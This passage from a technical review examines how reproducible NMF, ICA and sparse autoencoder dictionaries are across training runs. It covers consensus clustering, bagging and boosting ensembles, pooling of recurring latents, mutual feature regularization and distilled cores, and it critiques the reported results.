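Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, compared runs by how they grouped tumor samples. After each run, they assigned each sample to the component with the largest weight in that sample. They then made a table with a 1 for each pair of samples that shared a component and a 0 for every other pair. They averaged these tables over 20 to 100 runs to get the consensus matrix. An entry of 0.7 means the two samples shared a component in 70% of the runs. When the grouping is stable, nearly all entries are close to 0 or 1.

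Brunet and colleagues summarize this in one number, the cophenetic correlation. They build a tree that joins the samples in order of similarity, using one minus the consensus entry as the distance between two samples. The cophenetic correlation compares these distances with the heights at which the tree joins each pair. It equals 1 if every entry is 0 or 1, and it drops when many entries lie in between. They recommend choosing a number of components just before the correlation begins to fall.

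On 38 leukemia samples, two components separated the two main types of the disease, and three also separated the T-cell and B-cell forms of one type. Four components gave stable groups with no clear biological meaning, and five gave less stable groups. On 34 childhood brain tumors, the groups were stable with two, three and five components but not with four. With five, one group contained seven of the nine tumors of a subtype that two other clustering methods had failed to isolate.

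*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects that this procedure tests how the samples are sorted rather than the components themselves. Two overlapping components can produce four kinds of sample, depending on which are present, but Brunet and colleagues' rule allows only two classes. The objection would be much stronger for an SAE, which uses dozens of latents to describe each token. Two runs could have the same strongest latent for every token but differ in all the others.

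### Consensus NMF

Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, returned to clustering the components themselves. They wanted to find programs, meaning sets of genes that cells switch on together, in measurements of single cells. Their method works as follows:

1. Run NMF $R$ times with different seeds and the same number of components, $K$. Scale each component to length one and pool all $RK$ of them.
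2. For each component, compute the average distance to its $0.3R$ nearest neighbors in the pool. Discard the component if this distance exceeds a threshold. Kotliar and colleagues used thresholds between 0.03 and 0.10, chosen by inspecting the distances in each dataset.
3. Sort the remaining components into $K$ clusters with k-means.
4. Take the median of each cluster, gene by gene, as the consensus component.
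5. Hold these components fixed and compute how much of each one every cell uses, by nonnegative least squares. A last fit extends the components to genes left out of the earlier steps.

The second step removes components that fewer than about 30% of the runs found. In the three-run example, with the minus sign dropped because NMF allows no negative numbers, 30% of the runs rounds to one, so the step uses only the distance from each component to its nearest neighbor. That distance is 0 for the recurring components and 0.89, 0.63 and 0.63 for the others, so a threshold of 0.10 discards all three of the others. But the third step still has to form two clusters, and only three copies of one component remain. Consensus NMF therefore needs a $K$ at which about $K$ components recur.

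Kotliar and colleagues simulated 15,000 cells of 13 types. Some cells in four of the types also used a shared activity program. Over 200 runs, individual solutions often split one true program into several components or merged several programs into one. Consensus NMF identified 61% of the genes in the activity program at a false discovery rate of 5%. The same consensus procedure with ICA identified 57%, and sorting the cells by their true labels identified 56%. Consensus NMF also correctly classified 91% of the cells that used the program and 94% of those that didn't.

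These percentages don't measure what repetition adds, because none of them is for NMF run only once. Kotliar and colleagues compared single runs with the consensus in a separate test, counting how often each method recovered the true programs. The consensus did better, and the gain was largest for NMF and a topic model, the two methods whose runs varied most. This is better evidence than agreement between runs alone, since the true programs were known.

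### Choosing the number of components by stability

In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017) applied ICASSO to 37 sets of gene measurements from tumors. For each set, they tried between 2 and 100 components and ran ICA 100 times at each setting, for a total of more than 100,000 decompositions. The average quality index fell as the number of components grew, but the ten most stable components hardly changed. At high numbers, a large group of components had indices of only 0.2 to 0.4. Kairov and colleagues chose the number at which this unstable group begins to appear. They located it by fitting two straight lines to the ranked indices and finding where the lines cross. For the largest breast cancer dataset, this method gave 29 components.

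They then decomposed six independent breast cancer datasets, measured with different technologies, to test whether stable components recur across datasets. The components that were most stable within a dataset were also the most likely to have counterparts in the others. Ranking components by explained variance or non-Gaussianity predicted these matches much less well.

Stability is less reliable for choosing the number of components. McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, tried the two-line method on four bacterial datasets. It gave no stable answer for two and, judging by known gene regulation, too few components for the other two. The most stable $K$ was also wrong in a simulation by Kotliar and colleagues. They advise weighing stability against reconstruction error, and they found that most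 components stayed the same when $K$ changed by up to four.

Choosing the SAE width with the highest agreement across runs would usually select the narrowest dictionary, although wider ones contain more reproducible latents in total.

### Moving to tens of thousands of atoms

Pooling also works for SAE atoms, and Gerasimov and colleagues use it to build an SAE from recurring latents. The clustering is harder to apply to SAEs. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* gives a practical limit of 1,000 to 2,000 components in total, but ten SAEs with 131,072 latents each have 1.3 million atoms. A full table of their similarities would take up almost seven terabytes. K-means doesn't need this table, but its random initialization could change the consensus.

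McConn and colleagues use a clustering method that suits large dictionaries better. It groups components whose absolute correlation is at least 0.9 and requires about 50 components from 100 runs to form a dense group. It does not fix the number of clusters in advance. *iModulonMiner and PyModulon*, a more recent software package for gene data, follows the same rule. For SAEs, a program could search for close neighbors in blocks and store only their similarities.

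Repeated training also takes much more computation for SAEs than for ICA or NMF. Kairov and colleagues could compute over 2,000 ICA decompositions of a typical dataset in three to seven hours on a laptop. *ORAI1 mutation with mixed loss- and gain-of-function properties causes immunodeficiency and HLH*, a study of one patient's immune cells, ran NMF 200 times for each $K$ from 5 to 30, or 5,200 times in all. Few laboratories could train thousands of SAEs on a billion tokens each to choose one setting.

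Some of the formulas also need changing. ICASSO's index subtracts a cluster's average similarity to everything outside it. With thousands of atoms in 768 dimensions, this average is only about 0.03 if most atoms are unrelated, so a cluster with a near-duplicate scores almost as well as an isolated one. The similarity to the nearest other cluster would be more informative. The gene-by-gene median makes sense when each coordinate is a gene, but the coordinates of a language model's activations are largely arbitrary, so a centrotype is more suitable because it doesn't depend on them.

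Better clustering can't solve the problem of components splitting. When Kairov and colleagues raised the number of components to 100, about 15% of the earlier components split. One general immune component became separate components for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells, and both descriptions were correct. SAEs of the same width can differ in this way by chance. Suppose 60 of 100 runs learn one broad atom and the other 40 learn three narrow ones. A filter that keeps atoms found in at least half the runs keeps only the broad atom. Lowering the threshold to 30% keeps all four, giving a dictionary of overlapping atoms that no single run learned together.

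Filters can also discard rare components. If a latent appears in 20% of runs, neither filter will keep it, and adding runs only makes its removal more certain. Many SAE latents recur in some runs but not others, so the choice of threshold determines whether a large part of the dictionary is kept. Some of the removed latents may be real. Kairov and colleagues found that components dominated by a few genes were mostly unstable between runs, yet some recurred across independent datasets and involved genes linked to breast cancer. Kotliar and colleagues' method missed some rare cell types when the simulation used realistic proportions, but filtering can't be the only reason, because an ordinary clustering method without a filter missed rare types too.

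Repeating a method can't reveal an error that every run makes. When Kotliar and colleagues analyzed pancreas cells from four donors, consensus NMF learned one program for acinar cells from donors 1 and 3 and another for those from donors 2 and 4. In one of McConn and colleagues' datasets, a single gene dominated 51 of the 179 components that passed the filter, which they regard as a sign of too many components. Convex NMF's runs on DINOv2 also agreed closely but reconstructed poorly. For SAEs, the most likely sources of such shared errors are the training text and the width. ICASSO's bootstrapping doesn't help much, because it resamples the same data. A stricter test would train each SAE on a different collection of text, much as Kairov and colleagues compared separate patient groups.

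## Ensembling and pooling sparse autoencoders

Two groups have applied the idea behind consensus ICA and NMF to SAEs, treating each run as a sample and building the dictionary from several runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) keeps every latent from every run, because each run finds only some of the concepts in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues instead keep the latents that recur most often and build an ordinary-sized SAE from them.

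### Averaging several runs

The simplest ensemble averages the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. Gadgil and colleagues call this naive bagging. Ordinary bagging also trains each model on its own resampled dataset, but they omitted resampling to isolate the effect of the starting weights, and because resampling so many activations takes too much storage.

Let $W^{(j)}$, $z^{(j)}$ and $b^{(j)}$ be the decoder matrix, latent activations and decoder bias of SAE $j$. The average reconstruction is

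$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(W^{(j)}z^{(j)} + b^{(j)}\right) = \left[W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(J)}\right]\begin{bmatrix} z^{(1)}/J \\ \vdots \\ z^{(J)}/J \end{bmatrix} + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} b^{(j)}$$

The right-hand side is the output of one large SAE. Its dictionary contains the atoms of all $J$ dictionaries, and its activations are the original ones divided by $J$. Width and L0 therefore both grow $J$-fold. For example, eight TopK SAEs with $k=32$ give up to 256 active latents per token.

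Dividing by $J$ affects shared and unshared atoms differently. If all eight runs contain an atom and activate it at strength 4, the ensemble has eight copies at strength 0.5, which add up to the original 4. An atom with the same strength that appears in only one run contributes just 0.5. Deleting a shared concept from the model requires finding and removing all eight copies.

Averaging improves reconstruction because mistakes that differ between runs partly cancel. If $g_j(x)$ is the reconstruction from run $j$ and $m(x)$ is the average reconstruction over all possible seeds, the expected error is

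$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|x - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} g_j(x)\Big\|^2 = \|x - m(x)\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_1(x) - m(x)\|^2$$

The last term shrinks as $J$ grows. The first is the error that the runs have in common, which averaging cannot remove.

### Fitting what earlier SAEs missed

Boosting trains the SAEs one after another. The first reconstructs the activation, the second reconstructs the error that the first left behind, and so on:

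$$r_1 = x, \qquad r_{j+1} = r_j - g_j(r_j)$$

The final reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs. The atoms again combine into one wide dictionary, but with their activations at full strength. The SAEs must encode in sequence, because each one takes as input the residual left by those before it. Gadgil and colleagues proposed boosting to avoid the redundancy of bagging, since an SAE trained on a residual should be less likely to relearn what earlier SAEs already capture.

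### Eight SAEs against one

Gadgil and colleagues built ensembles of eight SAEs for three language models, training on 800 million tokens and repeating each experiment five times. They used L1 SAEs for the one-layer model GELU-1L, TopK SAEs with $k=128$ for Pythia-160M and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They report sparsity as the share of latents that are active. The approximate counts below are that share multiplied by the width.

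| Model | Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Squared error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Single SAE | 380 | 0.875 | 41.7 | 0.705 |
| GELU-1L | Bagging | 3,000 | 0.895 | 35.1 | 0.745 |
| GELU-1L | Boosting | 800 | 0.961 | 12.5 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | Single SAE | 128 | 0.906 | 33.0 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | Bagging | 1,024 | 0.929 | 24.7 | 0.731 |
| Pythia-160M | Boosting | 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.8 | 0.680 |
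| Gemma 2 2B | Single SAE | 950 | 0.920 | 716.7 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bagging | 7,600 | 0.974 | 234.1 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Boosting | 2,700 | 0.995 | 46.5 | 0.583 |

Both methods reconstruct better than a single SAE, and boosting is close to perfect. But none of the ensembles is sparse in any useful sense. Every ensemble in the table has more active latents than the activations have dimensions (512 in GELU-1L, 768 in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B). With suitable weights, 768 independent atoms can rebuild any activation in Pythia-160M exactly, so explaining 99.8% of the variance with 1,024 is a weak result. The relative measure of sparsity hides this because the width grows along with the number of active latents.

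Averaging eight runs removes seven-eighths of the error that varies between them, so the table can also be used to estimate how much of the error the runs share. The shared part makes up about 82% of a single SAE's error on GELU-1L, 71% on Pythia-160M and 23% on Gemma 2 2B. Averaging can't remove this part, so on Pythia-160M the error would not fall below about 23.5 however many runs were averaged.

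Gadgil and colleagues also trained single SAEs as wide as the ensembles. They tuned these to match the L0 of the boosted ensembles, because even a very small sparsity penalty left L0 below that of bagging. One of their tests replaces the language model's activations with their reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text, with 1 meaning no loss. On Pythia-160M, the original SAE scored 0.977, the wide one 0.978, bagging 0.983 and boosting 1.000. On Gemma 2 2B, both single SAEs scored 0.978 and both ensembles scored almost exactly 1.

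The wide SAE did surprisingly poorly on Pythia-160M. If its L0 matched the boosted ensemble's, it had about 1,024 active latents, eight times as many as the original SAE, yet it hardly did better. It may have trained badly, in which case the comparison overstates what ensembling adds.

### Why a larger pool scores higher

The agreement column uses a measure that Gadgil and colleagues call stability. For run $s$, whose dictionary has $m$ atoms, it is

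$$\text{Stability}_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{s' \ne s,\; j}\; a_i^{(s)} \cdot a_j^{(s')}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the other four runs and $j$ over all their atoms. This differs from the mean maximum cosine in taking the best match from all the other runs together. An atom needs a good match in only one of them.

Bagging raises this measure because each atom is compared with more SAEs. An atom from a single SAE is compared with four other SAEs, while an atom from a bagged ensemble is compared with four other ensembles, which contain 32 SAEs in total. Bagging trains each SAE exactly as before, so the atoms are no more reproducible. Apart from sampling noise, the whole gain from 0.677 to 0.731 on Pythia-160M must come from searching more dictionaries. The effect is largest for atoms that recur occasionally. An atom with a 10% chance of appearing in any one run has a 34% chance of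 appearing in at least one of four runs and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32.

The higher score is informative, though less so than its name suggests. If two laboratories each combine eight SAEs, an atom from one is more likely to have a counterpart among the other's 129,000. Boosting also gave each atom more candidates to match, yet its score barely changed. With the same number of candidates, boosted atoms would therefore probably agree less well than those of a single SAE. This may be because each later SAE fits a residual that depends on the seeds of all the earlier ones.

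Choi and colleagues measured how much duplicate atoms inflate agreement in dictionaries they trained without a learned encoder. In versions without their penalty on similar atoms, removing duplicates at a cosine threshold of 0.6 eliminated 41% of the atoms on CLIP and lowered agreement from 0.85 to 0.78. On Pythia-160M, it eliminated 29% and lowered agreement from 0.84 to 0.79.

Bagged ensembles contain even more duplicates. On Pythia-160M, 61% of the atoms in an ensemble had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7 with another atom in it. The remaining 39% had no counterpart in the other seven runs, which is close to the 35% that Paulo and Belrose found across nine SAEs on the same model.

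### One dictionary from the latents that recur

Removing duplicates from a bagged ensemble would leave mostly latents that only one run found. In the Pythia-160M ensemble, about 50,000 latents have no counterpart in another run. If the other 79,000 form groups of two to eight, keeping one latent from each group leaves between 10,000 and 39,000. Latents without a counterpart would then make up 56% to 84% of the pool, so a reproducible dictionary would require further selection.

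Gerasimov and colleagues select by reappearance rate, in four steps:

1. Go through the latents of the source runs in order. Add a latent to the pool only if its atom has a cosine below 0.7 with every atom already there.
2. For each pooled latent, compute the share of source runs that contain a match.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest shares.
4. Tune the new SAE on about 2 million tokens, 0.2% of what each source run used.

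The new SAE is no wider than its sources. Unlike consensus NMF, the procedure never averages atoms, so each atom in the starting dictionary comes from a single run.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 setting, an ordinary SAE had an explained variance of 0.892, and between 8% and 10% of its latents were unstable. As they added source runs, the unstable share of the pooled SAE fell, while its explained variance, after tuning, stayed close to that of the ordinary SAE. A modest number of runs was enough for stable latents to dominate. Even four runs distinguish very stable latents from very unstable ones fairly well. A latent with a 95% chance of appearing in any given run appears in all three of the other runs 86% of the time, while one with a 5% chance appears in at least one of them only 14% of the time.

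They also built SAEs from a random sample of the pool and from the latents that recurred least. The random sample came close to the most recurrent latents in explained variance, though the paper calls it somewhat worse in one place and essentially equal in another. The SAE built from the least recurrent latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same 2 million tokens of training. One likely reason is that unstable atoms occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, so a dictionary made only of unstable atoms covers the activation space poorly.

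Pooling cannot add many stable latents, because nearly every run already contains nearly all of them. About 52% of an ordinary SAE's latents were stable, or roughly 8,600. If each stable latent appears in at least 95% of runs, there can be only about 9,000 of them. The other 7,400 places in the pooled dictionary must go to latents that recur in some runs but not others. This fits the rates that Gerasimov and colleagues measured before tuning, the lowest of which was around 0.3. Pooling mostly replaces the least reproducible tenth of the dictionary with moderately reproducible latents.

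During tuning, some of the selected latents drifted toward directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions help reconstruction and are not accidental. The drift also suggests that longer tuning could undo part of the gain. Freezing the atoms and training only the encoder, much as consensus NMF holds its components fixed, would prevent the drift but probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

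The reappearance rate compares a pooled SAE with single runs, so it doesn't measure how well two pooled SAEs would agree with each other. A direct test would split the 96 runs in half and build a pooled SAE from each half. Latents near the cutoff could be selected in one half and not the other, since a rate of 0.3 estimated from 48 runs has a standard error of about 0.07. All 96 runs also used the same data order, which may inflate the reappearance rates.

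### When two latents count as the same

Pooling uses a cosine threshold of 0.7 to remove duplicates and to count reappearances. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives evidence that this threshold is too loose if matched latents should have the same effect on the model. In the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations and, separately, that of its Hungarian match in another run. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed.

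A simple rule predicted the outcome for all but 3.4% of pairs or fewer in each setting. It required a cosine of at least 0.96 between the atoms and at least 0.71 between the encoder rows. Geometry explains why 0.7 is not enough for the atoms. Suppose two latents fire on exactly the same inputs, their atoms have cosine $c$, and the second fires $r$ times as strongly as the first. The squared difference between what they add to the activations, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

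$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

The difference is smallest at $r = c$, where it equals $1 - c^2$. At $c = 0.7$ the minimum is 0.51, about twice Li's limit of 0.25. Meeting the limit at this layer requires a cosine of at least 0.87.

Deduplication at 0.7 can therefore discard latents that act differently from the ones it keeps. The result also depends on the processing order. For example, three atoms in a plane at 0, 41 and 82 degrees have a cosine of about 0.75 between neighbors and 0.14 between the outer two. Starting with the middle atom removes both of the others, while starting with an outer atom keeps both outer ones and removes the middle one.

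Choi and colleagues report a similar case. An L1 SAE trained on CLIP had a broad atom for beer bottles, while their own method found five narrower atoms for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. All five had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the broad atom but only about 0.5 with one another. A pool that added the broad atom first would leave out all five narrower ones.

A stricter threshold would keep more of these distinctions but also lower every reappearance rate and enlarge the pool. The mismatch may be smaller for language models. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, whereas Lim and colleagues found that matched latents in a language model mostly fire on the same tokens.

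### What the extra runs cost

The table compares the methods by size and redundancy. The first three rows are for Pythia-160M and the last is for GPT-2. An atom's near-duplicates are the other atoms in the same dictionary whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.7.

| Method | Training runs | Latents | Active latents | Latents with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE | 1 | 16,128 | 128 | 2% |
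| Bagging | 8, in parallel if desired | 129,024 | up to 1,024 | 61% |
| Boosting | 8, in sequence | 129,024 | up to 1,024 | 9% |
| Pooling | several, plus brief tuning | 16,384 | 64 | none before tuning |

Gadgil and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-160M on one Nvidia H100. The single SAE took 5.7 hours, the wide one 29, bagging 46 and boosting 48. With eight processors, bagging can finish in the time of a single run, but boosting can't because it trains the SAEs one after another. Both ensembles also give a researcher eight times as many latents to label as the single SAE.

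Pooling takes about as much training compute as bagging with the same number of runs, but the resulting SAE takes no more work to use or label than an ordinary one. Pooling also seems a better use of compute than a single long run for reducing instability. Ten source runs process 10 billion tokens in total, and one GPT-2 SAE trained on that many tokens still had about 8% unstable latents. Someone searching for a rare concept may still prefer a boosted or bagged ensemble, which keeps latents that appear in few runs.

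Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to reduce instability within a single run by reweighting the reconstruction error. For an error vector $r$ and activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they minimized

$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the usual squared error. Raising $\alpha$ toward 1 gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, where they suspected the unstable latents might lie. This reduced the share of unstable latents, but it also substantially reduced explained variance. Among the approaches they compared on GPT-2, only pooling combined few unstable latents with high explained variance. They caution that this result applies to dictionaries built from several runs, and does not show that a training objective could achieve the same in one run without losing accuracy.

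## Training several autoencoders to agree

Pooling selects recurring latents after the runs finish. Two other methods act during training. One trains several SAEs side by side and penalizes differences between them. The other trains SAEs in sequence and passes some weights from each run to the next.

### Mutual feature regularization

Marks and colleagues proposed the parallel method in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* and called it mutual feature regularization. They wanted more accurate atoms rather than reproducibility for its own sake. Their reasoning was that an atom learned by several SAEs is more likely to be a real feature of the data than one learned by a single SAE. To the usual losses of $N$ SAEs training on the same data, they add the penalty

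$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\text{MMCS}(W^{(i)},W^{(j)})\right)$$

MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity from SAE $i$ to SAE $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps the penalty on the same scale for any $N$. These SAEs use the transpose of the encoder as their decoder throughout training, so the penalty also aligns the encoder rows across SAEs.

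For the two three-atom dictionaries that illustrated the measures of agreement, the maxima were 0.95, 0.60 and 0.62, so the penalty at $\alpha = 3$ is about 0.83. Training lowers it by pulling A1 and B1 together, and by pulling both A2 and A3 toward B2. The penalty doesn't pull on B3, because B3 isn't the nearest neighbor of any atom in A. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage duplicates. It would be zero if every atom in A coincided with B2, and only the reconstruction loss prevents that.

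The method also restarts an SAE with new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive, because this is often a sign of a bad start. When Marks and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary SAEs on artificial data, they found a cluster of atoms that were very similar across the two SAEs but matched no true feature. The latents in this cluster seldom fired. Each SAE had either about 15 such atoms or about five, depending on its starting weights. Those with about 15 could often be identified within 100 training steps because unusually many of their latents were inactive.

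### Artificial data, GPT-2 and brain recordings

The artificial data had 512 true features in 256 dimensions, and the SAEs had 512 latents with $k=36$. Marks and colleagues say that 36 features were active in each input, three from each of 12 groups. But their formula for generating the data selects only one group per input, which would make only three features active. If the code followed the formula, $k$ was 12 times too large.

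In two ordinary SAEs, an atom's similarity to its partner in the other SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. This supports the idea behind the method, although the correlation accounts for only about 39% of the variation. Restarting bad SAEs raised the correlation to 0.668 before any penalty applied. SAEs trained with both restarts and the penalty recovered more of the true features than ordinary ones. But the penalty had little effect on reconstruction, since their final reconstruction loss differed by only 2.4% from that of SAEs trained with restarts alone, and a restart doesn't require a second SAE.

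Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs with 3,072 latents on the output of GPT-2's first feedforward block. They set $\alpha$ so that the penalty initially equaled the reconstruction loss, and phased the penalty in over 100 steps to keep the atoms from becoming too similar early on. The last two columns give GPT-2's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the block's output.

| $k$ | Error, ordinary | Error, with penalty | Change | Next-token loss, ordinary | Next-token loss, with penalty |
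|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% | 10.798 | 10.121 |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% | 10.300 | 9.782 |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% | 9.742 | 9.367 |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% | 10.505 | 10.136 |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% | 10.527 | 9.624 |

The figure in the paper's abstract for the best improvement in reconstruction, 21.21%, comes from dividing by the new error instead of the old one. The next-token losses are a bigger problem. GPT-2's own loss on this text is 3.12, and giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of 10.82. With any of these SAEs in place, GPT-2 therefore predicted text hardly better than uniform guessing would. Training lasted only 2 million tokens, compared with a billion in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. The penalty improved SAEs that were still too poor to use, so the results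 are weak evidence about well-trained ones.

The gains were smaller on electroencephalography (EEG) data, which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, and $k$ ranged from 12 to 60. The error fell from 0.32 to 0.30 at $k=24$ but rose from 0.20 to 0.21 at $k=60$. In both experiments, the penalty helped the sparser SAEs and hurt the least sparse one. This may be because the five SAEs in each group had different values of $k$ and worked best with different atoms, but the penalty pushed them toward the same ones.

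Neither experiment measured agreement between matched atoms. Marks and colleagues measured the distance between whole decoder matrices and found that SAEs trained with the penalty were further apart on average than ordinary ones. But this distance changes when the same atoms appear in a different order, so it doesn't show whether the dictionaries agree.

### Comparing separately trained groups

High cosine similarity between SAEs trained together under this penalty would show only that the optimizer had reduced the penalty. To test whether the penalty makes the result depend less on the seed, a researcher could train two such pairs independently, from different seeds, and compare an SAE from one pair with an SAE from the other. The penalty would have reduced the dependence if these two SAEs agreed better than two ordinary SAEs do. Marks and colleagues did not run this test, and no later study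 appears to have done so.

There are reasons to expect only a modest gain. A very strong penalty makes the SAEs in a group nearly identical, and identical SAEs have the same local optima as a single SAE. Two groups can still end up in different optima. Joint training could help if the members of a group settle on whatever most of them would have found alone. Suppose a region of activation space can be divided in two ways, and a group of five adopts the majority's choice:

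| Chance that a single run finds the commoner division | Agreement between two single runs | Agreement within a group | Agreement between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 100% | 57% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% | 98% |

In this idealized case, joint training helps a lot when the data already make one division more likely, but has no effect when both are equally likely. Agreement within the group looks perfect every time. Measuring the reappearance rate across enough groups, as Gerasimov and colleagues do across single runs, would show which latents benefit.

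The test would also have to account for compute. A group of five takes at least five times the compute of one SAE, and Marks and colleagues concede that this may be hard to justify for large models. The penalty adds a lot of computation in wide SAEs, because every training step compares each atom in one SAE with every atom in the other, for every pair of SAEs. The number of cosines per pair grows from about 9 million with 3,072 latents to 17 billion with 131,072. Training five SAEs separately would avoid computing the penalty, and their dictionaries could be pooled, so pooling is the natural method to compare against.

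### Treating the effect or the cause

Song and colleagues object that mutual feature regularization forces SAEs to align without addressing the reasons they differ. The objection is sound if the goal is to learn whether the data determine a dictionary. The penalty compares only weights, so training can reduce it by moving two atoms to any common direction, whether or not the data support that direction. The correlation of 0.625 between similarity and accuracy came from SAEs trained independently, and it may not hold once training rewards similarity directly. The cluster of matching but false atoms shows that even independently trained SAEs can learn the same wrong features.

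The objection matters less if the penalty is only meant to find better atoms, which was its original purpose. Whatever causes the autoencoders to disagree, the claim that the penalty finds better atoms needs to be tested against known features or on a practical task.

Choi and colleagues think the encoder's single pass is one cause of runs learning different dictionaries, and they try to remove it. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), replaces the encoder with an iterative algorithm that finds, for each input, the activations that best balance reconstruction against an L1 penalty. Because the penalty shrinks the activations, the method then recomputes the strengths of the chosen atoms without it. It updates the dictionary while holding the activations fixed. A further term pushes apart very similar atoms that fire on the same input.

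ConSDL trains each run separately, so its training doesn't force the runs to agree. Across two image models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its activations agreed 35.9% better. Its lead over the best of the six must be smaller. None of the six was trained with mutual feature regularization, so the two methods have not been compared directly. ConSDL also solves for each input's activations separately, which takes more computation than a single encoder pass.

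### Distilling a core over successive runs

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs one after another and carry the most useful latents forward. They start from a published Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Score the latents in the smallest prefix of the dictionary by their influence on the language model's next-token loss.
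2. Select the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Train a new SAE whose first encoder rows are frozen copies of the core's rows. Everything else starts again from random values, including the core's biases and atoms.

The score multiplies a gradient by an activation. For latent $j$ on token $u$, it is

$$\left|z_{u,j}\; g_u \cdot a_j\right|$$

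where $z_{u,j}$ is the latent's activation, $a_j$ is its unit-length atom and $g_u$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation vector. The product estimates how much the loss would change without the latent. If a latent fires at strength 4 and the loss changes by 0.02 per unit along its atom, the score is 0.08. Martin-Linares and Ling then take a high percentile of these scores over many tokens, such as the 99th, which favors latents that matter a great deal on some tokens over those that matter slightly on many.

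They ran seven cycles on 500 million tokens of text and kept the 197 latents that were in the core after both of the last two cycles, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The selection was less strict than that percentage suggests, because most of the 65,000 latents were never candidates. Only the previous core and the first group of other latents were eligible.

### Whether freezing makes persistence automatic

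Freezing a core latent's encoder row guarantees that the row is the same in the next SAE. All 197 final latents were in the core after the sixth cycle, so their rows were frozen throughout the seventh. Their survival is therefore not evidence that a fresh run would have found the same rows.

Each core latent still had to be selected again with a new bias and a new atom, and many were not. In shorter trials with different sparsity settings, cores carried over substantially only at $k=160$ and $k=320$. They barely carried over for $k$ between 20 and 80, although the rows were frozen there too. Training collapsed at $k=640$.

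Martin-Linares and Ling also trained an SAE with a frozen core of random rows. It gradually stopped using those rows, whereas an SAE with the distilled core kept using its core. This shows that the distilled rows are better than random ones, as one would expect of rows taken from a trained SAE. A control with the 197 highest-scoring latents from a single ordinary run would show whether the repeated cycles add anything. Core latents also had the advantages of being exempt from the sparsity limit during the cycles and of starting with trained encoder rows, while the other latents started with random ones.

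All seven cycles descend from one published SAE, so the core may also reflect that SAE's starting weights. Repeating the whole procedure from an SAE with another seed would show how many of the 197 latents return, but Martin-Linares and Ling did not do this. They could get some evidence with less compute by comparing the atoms that core latents learned in successive cycles. The atoms started from random values each time, so any similarity would have to develop during training, although the frozen encoder rows would encourage it. They claim consistency only in what the latents detect, and accept that a core latent's threshold and its effect on the reconstruction can change between runs.

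Jedryszek and Crook see a parallel with their own weight penalty, which left 1,699 live latents out of 16,384. They suggest that ordinary dictionaries are largely redundant and that different ways of simplifying them lead to similarly compact sets. The comparison is weak because the 197 latents are not a complete dictionary. The SAEs built on them still train more than 65,000 other latents, and the method does nothing to make those latents match between runs.

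The method therefore requires seven training runs to get reusable encoder rows for 0.3% of the dictionary. After that, each new SAE takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one. SAEs built on the core matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several standard tests, but their automatic interpretability scores dropped sharply when few latents were active.

### Shared dictionaries for different language models

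No 2026 paper appears to have proposed a new penalty on disagreement between seeds. The closest work trains SAEs for several language models together, so that one set of labels can serve them all. Atoms from different models lie in different spaces, where cosine similarity between them is meaningless, so these methods align the latents' activations instead. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the latents into shared and private ones. Its loss encourages each shared latent to fire on the same inputs in every model, with similar strength. Another term trains the shared latents to reconstruct the models' activations on their own, so that reconstruction doesn't depend mostly on the private ones. Runs with different seeds could also divide their latents this way, to agree on part of a dictionary without being forced to agree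 on the rest.

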